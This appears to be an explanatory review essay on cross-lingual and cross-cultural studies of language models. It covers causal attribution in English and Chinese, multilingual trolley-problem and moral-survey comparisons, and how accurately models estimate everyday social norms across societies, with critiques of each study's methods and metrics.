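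The two attribution results are the strongest evidence in the study that language evokes a culture's way of thinking, but the effects are small: 0.23 for individual causes and 0.34 for collective ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rating for individual causes would be lower in a randomly chosen Chinese run than in a randomly chosen English run about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if language had no effect. The rating for collective causes would be higher in the Chinese run about 60 percent of the time.

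The changes look even smaller relative to the rating scale, where the drop of 0.06 is one percent of the distance from 1 to 7. In the Taiwanese study of the two murders, changing the story moved ratings of character about 16 times as much, so the story's content apparently has a far larger effect.

Overall, the two models also preferred individual causes to collective ones in both languages. They rated individual causes 1.81 points higher in English and 1.63 points higher in Chinese, a gap about a tenth smaller. These ratings suggest that, if asked in Chinese why the colleague was late, the models would still mention causes related to the colleague first.

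That small average combines different results from the two models. ERNIE gave individual causes less weight in Chinese, by about 0.18 points judging from the reported statistics, while GPT-4o showed no reliable change.

It's also hard to be sure that language caused the shift, because the two versions of the story differ slightly. The English one calls the latecomer "Z", while the Chinese one uses Xiao Li, a familiar way of addressing a younger colleague. The English text mentions "a group of coworkers", while the Chinese text mentions a team, and the idea of a team may make collective causes easier to think of. One hundred runs can show that these two texts produce different ratings, but the experiment used only one story, with one wording per language. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might have changed their results.

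The task also measured something slightly different from the other studies. Hu and colleagues based it on research that compares blaming an individual with blaming a group, such as a badly organized team. To the latecomer, a team's bad habits are a circumstance, but unlike a heavy snowfall, they also reflect the team's character.

When describing a scene, East Asians usually mention more of the background than Americans do, but the models listed more background objects in English than in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write more in English, and longer descriptions have room for more objects. They used two other language models to count the objects and did not measure how well those counts agreed with human ones.

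### Grouping, where two large effects cancel out

Hu and colleagues' own figures support a different conclusion from the one they drew about the grouping task. The average scores were 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, which seems to show no effect of language. They took this as evidence that the relationships between such concepts stay stable in a model whichever language someone uses.

They report that ERNIE scored 6.78 in English and 5.30 in Chinese, so it grouped items less by relationship in Chinese, the opposite of what would be expected from research on people. Each model had the same number of runs in each language, so, given the averages, GPT-4o must have scored about 7.30 in English and 8.90 in Chinese.

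| Model | English | Chinese | Change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 7.30 | about 8.90 | 1.60 more relational |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 | 1.48 less relational |

Language therefore had a substantial effect on both models, but the two effects cancelled out in the average. GPT-4o's answers shifted in the same direction as those of the bilinguals from mainland China and Taiwan in the 2004 experiment. ERNIE's shifted the other way, though one might expect ERNIE to resemble the bilinguals more. An average over several models, including Sun and Wang's average over eight, can be close to zero even when language affects the individual models.

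The choice of items may partly explain the results. Chinese words sometimes contain a character that marks their category, as when "train" and "car" end in the same character. This could make some categorical pairs more obvious in Chinese than in English, which would help explain ERNIE's scores but not GPT-4o's. Testing this would require many triads, some with such overlaps and some without.

The company behind a model did not predict its style either. Across both languages, GPT-4o averaged 8.10 and ERNIE 6.04, so the American model grouped items more like East Asians than the Chinese model did. Other measures may give different results. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, concluded that models developed in different cultural contexts have distinct cultural perspectives.

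### Putting the effect before the cause

Language may affect how well a model follows a causal explanation rather than which explanation it prefers. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with BICAUSE, a set of 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions. A typical chain is "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." The model must then complete a sentence about the final result of the toaster heating. The reversed version mentions the aroma first, then the bread toasting, then the toaster.

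These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |

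(Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and more of them generally make a model more capable.) Reversing the order hardly affected the smallest Qwen model in English but cost it more than 14 points in Chinese. To find out why, Wang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it processes later ones. If $A_{j,i}$ is the weight that word $j$ gives to an earlier word $i$ in a text of $T$ words, then the average attention that word $i$ receives is

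$$r_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{j>i} A_{j,i}.$$

They calculated this for each part of the chain at each layer of the model. In the reversed Chinese sentences, the smallest Qwen model gave disproportionate attention to the opening phrase, which now stated the final effect. The researchers explain this by suggesting that Chinese writers usually put causes first, so the model learned to treat whatever comes first as the cause. English writers often put the result first and add "because", so the model had more exposure to both orders. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues inferred, rather than counted, how often each order appears in the training text.

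The problem also disappears in larger Qwen models. From 7 billion parameters upward, they did at least as well on reversed Chinese sentences as on normal ones. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model still lost 7 points on reversed sentences in Chinese and only 2 in English, so size alone may not be enough. All of these models are much weaker than those people use now, and there is little reason to expect a leading model of 2026 to have the same problem.

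BICAUSE differs from the attribution experiments because its sentences state the causes, so the model has to keep track of them rather than decide whether to blame a person or a situation. The results are a reminder that a model can answer differently in Chinese because it has misread the sentence. Attribution experiments should check that the model has understood the story equally well in both languages before treating a difference in its answers as cultural.

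### Personality tests in two languages

If a model's answers to almost any questionnaire change with the language, a change in its answers about causes is weaker evidence that its causal assumptions have changed. A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* suggests this concern is real. Researchers in China gave a standard 60-item personality test, the Big Five Inventory-2, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 3.5 and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. They ran the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and also gave it to Le Chat in French. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, they found that language by itself can substantially change the personality traits a model's answers reflect.

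The results contrast with Sun and Wang's, even though both teams tested DeepSeek-V3 and closely related versions of several other models. A personality test asks for a self-description, which a model has to make up from whatever associations the language brings with it. Sun and Wang asked for judgments about detailed scenarios and told the models to use only the information in them, so language could affect the answers much less.

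Some of the effect may come from rating habits. Hu and colleagues asked their models how often they would ideally like to have various feelings, because Americans tend to prefer excitement and Chinese people calm. English prompts raised the ratings of both excited feelings (from 4.12 to 4.52) and calm ones (from 4.72 to 4.93). In English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum rating in all 100 runs. This looks like a general tendency to rate anything pleasant highly rather than an American ideal. Similarly, a model that agrees more readily in Chinese would look more collectivist on any questionnaire that counts agreement as collectivism.

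A hint about the user's country can have a similar effect without any change of language. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used in the chat* describes a study in which ChatGPT's personality scores varied between languages. The scores also varied between English speakers from different countries, in line with national stereotypes. Like the sentence about being born and living in China, this suggests that part of the apparent effect of language comes from the model's assumptions about a typical speaker.

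### Whether language switches a model's causal assumptions

The evidence so far is against a switch, in which a model would mostly attribute behavior to character in English and to circumstances in Chinese across many different stories. Hu and colleagues' models put the individual first in both languages. Lu and colleagues found a relative shift toward circumstances in two models, but a model can make that shift and still give character as the main cause in both languages. Sun and Wang's experiment can't settle the matter because its instructions would have weakened any switch.

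Language probably does sometimes change how much weight a model gives to particular causes. The change depends on the model and can go in either direction, which is clearest in the grouping results. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a user who writes in Chinese gets a Chinese default. Even a consistent shift wouldn't make a model comparable to bilingual people, because priming has often failed in Hong Kong.

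Newer models may also be less sensitive to language than GPT-4 was, perhaps because they represent many concepts similarly across languages. But the three teams changed the questions as well as the models, so their results can't show whether this is true. A better comparison would give current models Lu and colleagues' original stories, without naming a society, and use several translations of each story. If two Chinese translations of a story produced answers that differed as much as those to the English and Chinese versions, the difference would have more to do with wording than with culture.

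Ratings also leave out an important part of causal explanation, because the researchers supply the list of causes. When a user asks why a colleague is always late, the model has to come up with the reasons itself, and its choice of reasons reveals its assumptions. Morris and Peng's newspaper comparison measured something similar. Researchers could do the same for a model by asking it for an explanation in its own words, in both languages, and counting how often it mentions character and circumstances.

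## Moral dilemmas put to models in many languages

The studies of causal explanation compared only two languages. Moral dilemmas allow a much wider comparison because the Moral Machine game collected enough choices about runaway cars to cover players in 130 countries individually. If a model learns a society's moral assumptions along with its language, its choices in each language should resemble those of its speakers.

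### The runaway car in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 short scenarios in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. In each one, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill one of two groups. The scenarios vary six of the game's nine factors: species, number, sex, age, fitness and social status. Each prompt stops mid-sentence, and the model has to finish the sentence by naming the group the car should save. The researchers tested 19 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's Llama.

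Take a scenario with a boy and an elderly man. The model gets it twice, once with the boy listed first and once with the man first. If it saves the boy both times, that adds two choices in favor of the young. The share of all such choices that spare the younger side is the model's age preference. The other five preferences work the same way. If $m_k$ is the model's preference on factor $k$ and $h_k$ is people's, the misalignment score is the distance between the two sets:

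$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

A perfect match scores 0, and the worst possible score is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. The table shows the calculation for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using its average preferences across languages. The human figures are invented for the example, though the one for age is close to the Moral Machine's worldwide average.

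| Preference | Llama 3.1 70B | People (invented) | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young over old | 0.763 | 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.702 | 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.0104 |
| Women over men | 0.846 | 0.55 | 0.296 | 0.0876 |
| High status over low | 0.657 | 0.65 | 0.007 | 0.0000 |
| Humans over pets | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.0050 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.804 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.0029 |

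The squares add up to 0.106, so the score is 0.33. The preference for women accounts for more than 80 percent of the total.

Jin and colleagues report a worse score for this model, 0.55, partly because they score each language separately and then average the scores, weighted by the number of speakers. A model that favors women too much in one language and too little in another can have a reasonable average preference and still score badly in both.

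To score countries, the researchers listed each country's main languages and suggested averaging those languages' scores, weighted by number of speakers. The list is crude: it includes only English for Ghana and Rwanda, and only French for Senegal. According to an appendix, the main analysis doesn't use these country scores, so the study provides better evidence about languages than about countries.

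### A score that rewards indecision

Llama 3.1 70B had the best score of the 19 models. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o mini was last at 1.45 (lower is better). Gender was the most telling difference between models and people, as models' gender preferences had a correlation of 0.87 with their overall scores. The worst-scoring models tended to have extreme preferences for women, the young and people of high status. GPT-4o mini also chose humans over pets every time, which counts as an error because some players saved the pets.

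This is a peculiar way to measure agreement. Someone who flipped a coin for every choice would have a preference of 0.5 on all six factors, and would score 0.50 against the invented people in the table. That is better than the best model's reported score. Someone who always sided with the majority would score 0.81. A model therefore does well by being as divided as a whole population, even though each user gets only one answer. (GPT-4o mini's 1.45 is too high for decisiveness alone to explain, so it presumably also made choices that most people would reject, or its refusals affected the count.)

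The same problem affects the study's most encouraging result, that models did no worse in less widely spoken languages. For every model, the correlation between a language's score and its number of speakers was close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.38 in Chinese, but 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. But a model that barely understood Luxembourgish and answered at random would also get a respectable score. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text a model has learned from, because some widely spoken languages have relatively little text online. An earlier version of the paper, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, reported that models matched people better in some languages, such as English and Korean, than in others.

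Language changed the models' choices, but the differences did not match cultural ones. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, English, Arabic and French ended up together, although the Moral Machine put their speakers' countries in three different clusters. Dutch ended up with Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba in a group where the model gave animals more weight. Many of the languages in that group have little text online, so for most of them, a simpler explanation than a shared cultural preference is that the model made more mistakes.

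### Newer models, fewer languages

Nobody seems to have rerun the full test on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies use fewer languages and mostly replace the runaway car with more ordinary dilemmas.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. For one of their four sets of dilemmas, researchers collected judgments separately from speakers of each language. The models' agreement with those speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Jin and colleagues did not find this inequality. It may not reflect a moral difference, because guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure if the correct yes-or-no answers split evenly. The Hindi score of 0.32 suggests that many of the models, some of which are very small,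 could not handle the task in Hindi at all.

Larger models varied much less across languages. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate the acceptability of acts such as paying an official informally to get a permit, in nine languages ranging from Danish to Bengali. The premise was that people who live with corrupt institutions may judge a bribe more leniently. In the first study, language explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the differences did not follow the quality of each country's institutions.

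Powdthavee suspected that words like "bribe" trigger a uniform answer that models learn in post-training, so a second study described similar situations without naming what was wrong with the institutions. Ratings varied more between languages than they did for purely personal dilemmas, but not reliably more than for the explicit versions, the main comparison planned in advance. The differences matched institutional quality only after Powdthavee removed Chinese from the analysis, a choice made after seeing the results, so the hypothesis still needs a test.

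The language a model reasons in may affect its moral verdicts more than the language of the prompt. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested nine models on English and Chinese dilemmas, varying the two languages separately. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the prompt language. If a model reasons in English before it answers in Chinese, studies that change only the prompt's language could miss much of the effect of language.

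The clearest change over time is that models have become more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which the only way to do some good is to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Most models usually kept to the rule, and newer ones tended to do so more firmly. A 2023 study with the same kind of dilemma had found much more uncertainty. On Jin and colleagues' measure, this change would make newer models look less human. Which rule the models choose also matters more, because users who get a firm answer have less reason to suspect that people elsewhere would disagree.

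### Divorce, homosexuality and purity

Earlier work relied on surveys. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) compared models' moral judgments with World Values Survey ratings of 19 topics in 55 countries and Pew Research Center ratings of eight topics in 40 countries. The paper's scale runs from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

Two follow-ups used the same surveys. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models' ratings were more permissive than people's and varied less between countries. Countries disagree sharply about homosexuality, but the models Qwen and BLOOM placed it among the topics on which countries agree most. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models and post-trained models often matched the surveys better,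 but could still be far off for countries outside the West.

These studies mostly concern models' knowledge of named countries. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the survey questions in each country's own languages, which comes closer to testing its default assumptions. On divorce, abortion and similar topics, its answers stayed within the range typical of WEIRD societies. On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, its answers condemned the act almost equally in every language, and more harshly than people do. The uniform bribe ratings in Powdthavee's study fit this pattern. Condemning fare dodging in every language reflects a stricter rule than any population follows more than it reflects a Western assumption.

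Moral foundations questionnaires cover broader concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, which includes ideas of sanctity and degradation. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave models one of these questionnaires in several languages to test whether their answers matched those of each language's speakers. The largest comparison, by Aliah Zewail and colleagues, used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. Zewail's team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would respond (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*). The models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States and Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated purity in most countries. Using local languages in nine countries did not remove the pattern for non-Western populations.

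That result is again about knowledge, and a model could underestimate the importance of purity in Morocco while still giving it plenty of weight in its own verdicts. Farid and colleagues found tentative evidence that models do give purity some weight. In English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi, models were less likely to permit an act when the dilemma contained more words associated with sanctity. But the word list was translated from English, and when the researchers looked instead at the values of the people who had judged the dilemmas, sanctity predicted the models' choices only in Russian.

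### Mistakes, relatives and friends

No published study seems to have tested whether models weigh intent as people in small-scale societies do. The comparison would be useful because Barrett and colleagues found that some societies judge a man who takes the wrong bag by mistake far more leniently than a thief, while others hardly distinguish the two.

The closest tests compare models' judgments with those of online raters. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged ten scenarios in which someone causes harm while doing good. Both people and models found the harm more intentional and less permissible when it was avoidable and a means to the good result. *MoCa* (2023) varied similar features. The models make some of the distinctions behind the trolley problem, as do people in 42 countries. But the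 people in these scenarios cause harm knowingly, so the results don't show how a model would judge the man with the wrong bag, who made a mistake.

A direct test would also need new stories. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four models matched people's ratings of 30 well-known moral scenarios but not how those ratings shifted after small changes in wording. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. A model could similarly recognize a published story about an accident and give the usual verdict, even if the accident had no effect on its answer.

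*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models nearly always answered that reporting the crime is right. When asked whether people do report such crimes, they said yes much less often for friends and relatives, and gave loyalty as a reason. But when asked what they would do themselves, they mostly chose to report the crime, evidently giving loyalty little weight in their own decisions.

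Sauter and Schirmer compared how models and people responded when dilemmas were rewritten so that breaking the rule would help a relative instead of a stranger, or so that the benefits were more explicit. Among 132 people, a personal tie raised the share who would break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, and explicit benefits raised it by 8.3. Most models reacted more to the benefits than to the personal tie, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the exceptions.

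Neither study has human answers from several countries, so neither can show where models fall within the human range. Still, people in some societies put loyalty to kin well ahead of fairness to strangers, and a model that would almost always report a brother is unlikely to match their judgment. The same may be true of nepotism. In Powdthavee's second study, the two scenarios where the models' answers varied least across languages both involved choosing between family and merit. Powdthavee suggests that people's intuitions about nepotism may be stable across cultures, but the study had no human ratings, and the models may simply apply one rule in every language.

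### How much a forced choice reveals

Few people will ask a chatbot whom a car should kill, and a model may decline to choose unless pushed. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3 refused 12.1 percent of the time and newer models refused much more often, even when given an unfinished sentence that pushed them to answer. Models usually gave definite answers about species and number of lives but avoided choosing by gender. Because models often refuse to choose by gender by default, a forced answer measures something a user would rarely see.

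The format of a question can also bias a model's answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models favored inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes". In a yes-or-no version of the trolley problem, that bias would look like a moral objection to sacrificing anyone. Jin and colleagues avoided this by listing two victims in both orders, and most of their models chose the same victim in both orders at least 95 percent of the time.

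A matching verdict also gives little evidence that a model weighs the same considerations as people. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas. But when benefits and emotional details were added, its answers shifted more like people's did than the answers of several models with better agreement. Such shifts matter a great deal in everyday advice, since users describe particular relatives and consequences. Car dilemmas are still useful for comparing many countries on a single factor, but the studies of bribery, whistleblowing and family favors are a better guide to the advice users would get.

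### What a translated dilemma carries with it

Even an accurately translated story can be foreign to the culture of its new readers. Jin and colleagues used Google to translate dilemmas about characters such as executives, homeless people and dogs, whose standing may differ from place to place. The Moral Machine's players judged much the same characters, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither the players nor the models were given dilemmas that people in each society had thought worth asking about. *Geometry of Values* (2026) uses its machine-translated dilemmas to test whether a model's behavior carries over between languages, and does not claim that the dilemmas mean the same thing in each culture.

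Even the accuracy of the translations is uncertain. Jin and colleagues collected 169 sets of ratings covering 44 of the languages. Danish scored a perfect 5 and Polish 2.26, but each score came from a single rater, so the gap probably reflects the raters more than the translations.

To check whether adaptation helps, Powdthavee's first study used both direct translations and versions rewritten to sound natural in each language. Which version was used made no reliable difference to the main result. But GPT-4o wrote both versions, so the adapted stories may reflect its assumptions about Bengali or Danish life.

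The alternative is to start with dilemmas from each society. Farid and colleagues found a gap between English and Hindi using judgments collected in each language, so translation can't fully explain it. They also took Chinese dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged and translated them into the other five languages. If a story's original language gave models better access to its assumptions, the models should have agreed with the annotators most in Chinese. Agreement was highest in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

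Local dilemmas have the opposite weakness, because a difference between countries may come from the stories rather than from how people judge them. Researchers could separate these two causes by using dilemmas from several societies, translating each set into all the languages, and asking people in every society to judge all of them, including those they find strange.

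## Tests of what models know about everyday life in different societies

Everyday advice often depends on small local facts, such as whether people eat on buses or what games they play at a harvest festival. A model that doesn't know these facts can't give good advice, however carefully the user describes the setting. Some researchers test this by asking models to estimate how people in a society rate ordinary behavior, then comparing the estimates with surveys. Others ask models practical questions that local people wrote and answered.

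In one study, models estimate American norms more accurately than almost any American, but in another they are poor at identifying which societies are stricter than others.

### Predicting what Americans consider appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans, who judged how appropriate a behavior is in a given situation, such as crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of 555 such combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each combination received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked models to estimate the average rating for each combination, then measured how far each model's estimates and each person's own ratings were from the real averages.

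GPT-4.5 estimated American norms more accurately than each of the 555 people it was compared with. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7 percent of them, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96 percent. A 2026 article by Eriksson, Karlsson and others, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, also found that models estimate American norms more accurately than most participants do, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*.

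The 2025 comparison gives the models an advantage because they estimated the average rating, while people gave their own. Someone who hates phone calls on buses might rate them 2 while knowing that most people would say 5, and the study would count that as an error of 3 points. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness reports a shared standard more than a personal preference. That is partly right, but participants in *Whose Norms?* readily distinguished the two. A fairer test would ask people to estimate the average too.

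GPT-4.5 also made some large errors. It estimated an average rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.43, perhaps because the raters were thinking of Bibles and hymn books. For waving to a friend in one's own room, it estimated 3.02, and the actual average was 7.72. Models from different companies made correlated errors, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

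### Agreeing with a majority and predicting it

The test by Nguyen and colleagues scored models on whether they agreed with the majority as well as on whether they could predict its view, and most models scored below the median American. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it gained credit for awareness and lost credit for consensus. Strimling's team would have counted only the prediction. Models gave different answers to the two questions about 10 percent of the time, mostly on aphorisms.

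Within a family of models, a model ten times as large scored 8.6 points higher on average. The pattern was much less consistent across families. Flan-T5-XXL, an old open model that probably learned from far less text, scored about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4. A model's score also wasn't reliably linked to how often users preferred its answers on LMArena, a website where people compare two models side by side. Users evidently don't choose models for sharing their common sense, at least as this test measures it.

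The same study tested whether a model can stand in for a population. If a model answered "yes" to a claim with a probability of 0.9, the researchers treated that as 90 percent of a simulated population agreeing. They scored each claim for this population and correlated the scores with those from real people. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for the newer GPT-4o.

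For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues split the human raters into random halves, whose scores correlated at 0.60. This baseline is rather low because each half provided only about 11 ratings per claim. The usual correction for sample size suggests that a perfect estimate of the population's views would correlate at about 0.87 with the scores from all the raters. The models were therefore further from simulating Americans than they appear when 0.43 is compared with 0.60.

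Some simulated populations also differed from people in the kinds of statements they judged to be common sense. People find literal statements more commonsensical than figures of speech, but the population simulated with Gemini Pro 1.0 tended to favor figurative lines such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth."

### Estimating 150 norms in 90 societies

The most thorough test outside the United States is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), by Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling. They compared models' estimates with a survey in which Eriksson and colleagues asked people in 90 societies about 150 everyday scenarios. They asked each model to imagine that people from a named society had rated a scenario, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 to 2.5, and to estimate the average rating. They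 formed two hypotheses from GPT-5's results and preregistered them before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results for all three confirmed both hypotheses.

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, or about which ones are strict and which permissive. Compression measures the first error. It is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey, so a value below 1 means societies look too similar. Cross-cultural accuracy measures the second, as the correlation across societies between the estimates and the surveyed ratings. If $e_j$ is the estimate for society $j$, $s_j$ is the surveyed rating, and SD is the standard deviation, then for one scenario

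$$\text{compression} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(e)}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)(s_j-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2\,\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}}.$$

Three invented societies show how these can come apart. Suppose the scenario is eating on a bus, and three imaginary models estimate its rating in each society:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
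| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model X | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Model Z | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The surveyed ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Model X's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, so its compression is 0.4. It still ranks the societies correctly, and anyone who knew about the compression could correct it by multiplying the estimates by 2.5. Model Y's estimates have the correct standard deviation of 1, but it assigns the high and low values to the wrong societies.

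Model Z makes both errors. Its correlation is the sum of the products, $(-1)(0.1) + (0)(-0.5) + (1)(0.4) = 0.3$, divided by $\sqrt{2 \times 0.42} \approx 0.92$, which gives 0.33. Stretching its estimates wouldn't help, because Society B would still rank as the strictest.

The four real models resemble Model Z:

| Model | Compression | Average correlation | Correlation corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
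| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The models' estimates showed less than half of the variation between societies found in the survey, and for half or more of the scenarios, the correlation between estimates and survey ratings was below about 0.3. Noise in the survey explains little of this weak correlation, since perfect estimates would still have reached an average of about 0.90. The estimates still varied too little between societies when the models were asked directly how appropriate a behavior is, or when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Because most of the survey's participants were students, the team also told GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings, but this raised its average correlation with those ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

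Some compression is sensible, because someone who knows little about how societies differ does best to guess that they are similar. To minimize the average squared error, estimates should vary only $r$ times as much as the survey does, which for GPT-5 would mean a compression of about 0.27 instead of 0.49. This is only a rough guide, since it treats the averages as if they described a single scenario. By that standard, the models state larger differences than their knowledge justifies. The weak correlations are therefore a more serious problem than the compression, and rescaling the estimates would not fix them.

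### Why good American estimates don't carry over

The 90-society results are more consistent with the American ones than they appear. Within a single society, the models' estimates across the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. The models correctly distinguish laughing at a party from laughing at a funeral, as people do nearly everywhere. A model could therefore do well in any one country by giving much the same answers for all of them. A test in one country mostly measures knowledge of situations and shows little about whether the model knows how that country differs from others.

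Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that the models exaggerated the differences between situations, such as a party and a funeral. Within a society, the models' estimates varied 1.33 to 1.58 times as much as people's ratings. So a general tendency to give moderate numbers doesn't explain why the models understate the differences between societies, such as Sweden and Ethiopia.

The team also repeated the comparison with individual people. On average across societies, GPT-5's estimates were more accurate than 55 percent of respondents' own ratings, compared with 97.8 percent in the earlier American study. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average was 82 percent. Results ranged from 2 percent of respondents in one society for GPT-5.4 to 99 percent in another for Claude and Gemini. The American percentages therefore don't apply everywhere, though location may not explain the whole drop, because the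 two studies used different scenarios and scales.

### Kissing, talking and reading the newspaper

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. These are GPT-5's average correlations for some of the 15 behaviors:

| Behavior | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 |
| Eating | 0.33 |
| Bargaining | 0.12 |
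| Reading the newspaper | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The other three models produced a very similar order. The behaviors at the top are mostly ones that people object to as vulgar rather than inconsiderate or senseless. Scenarios that attracted more complaints of vulgarity had clearly higher correlations even after Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling adjusted for how much societies differ about each behavior. The adjustment matters because societies might differ more about vulgar behaviors, which would give a model more variation to detect.

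They suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. This makes sense because writers often leave out what seems obvious. A guidebook may well warn couples against kissing in the street, but it is unlikely to mention how people feel about someone reading a newspaper in a restaurant. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviors.

Tests that focus on sex, divorce and other controversial subjects may make models seem more accurate about a society than they are. The moral surveys that researchers have given to models feature these subjects prominently. A model might estimate a country's views on kissing fairly well but do very poorly at predicting how people there expect strangers to talk to each other.

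The models were also mostly poor at estimating changes over time. Eriksson and the others asked them what the ratings would have been twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with the difference between the new survey and Gelfand's. Gemini got the direction right in 65 percent of scenarios, and the other three models in 46 to 52 percent. Always guessing that behavior had become more acceptable would have been right in 56 percent.

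### Rich countries and local languages

All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies. After the researchers removed differences in overall strictness, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. A likely explanation is that models have learned more about rich countries, whose people write more of the text online.

That explanation may be wrong. Developed societies tended to have less unusual norms and sharper contrasts between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. A model that gives similar answers everywhere and exaggerates contrasts would estimate such societies more accurately, even if it knew nothing specific about them. When Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling adjusted for these features, most of the link with development disappeared, and for some models all of it did. The adjustment doesn't settle the question, because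 development and sharp contrasts are too closely correlated ($r = 0.71$) to separate cleanly.

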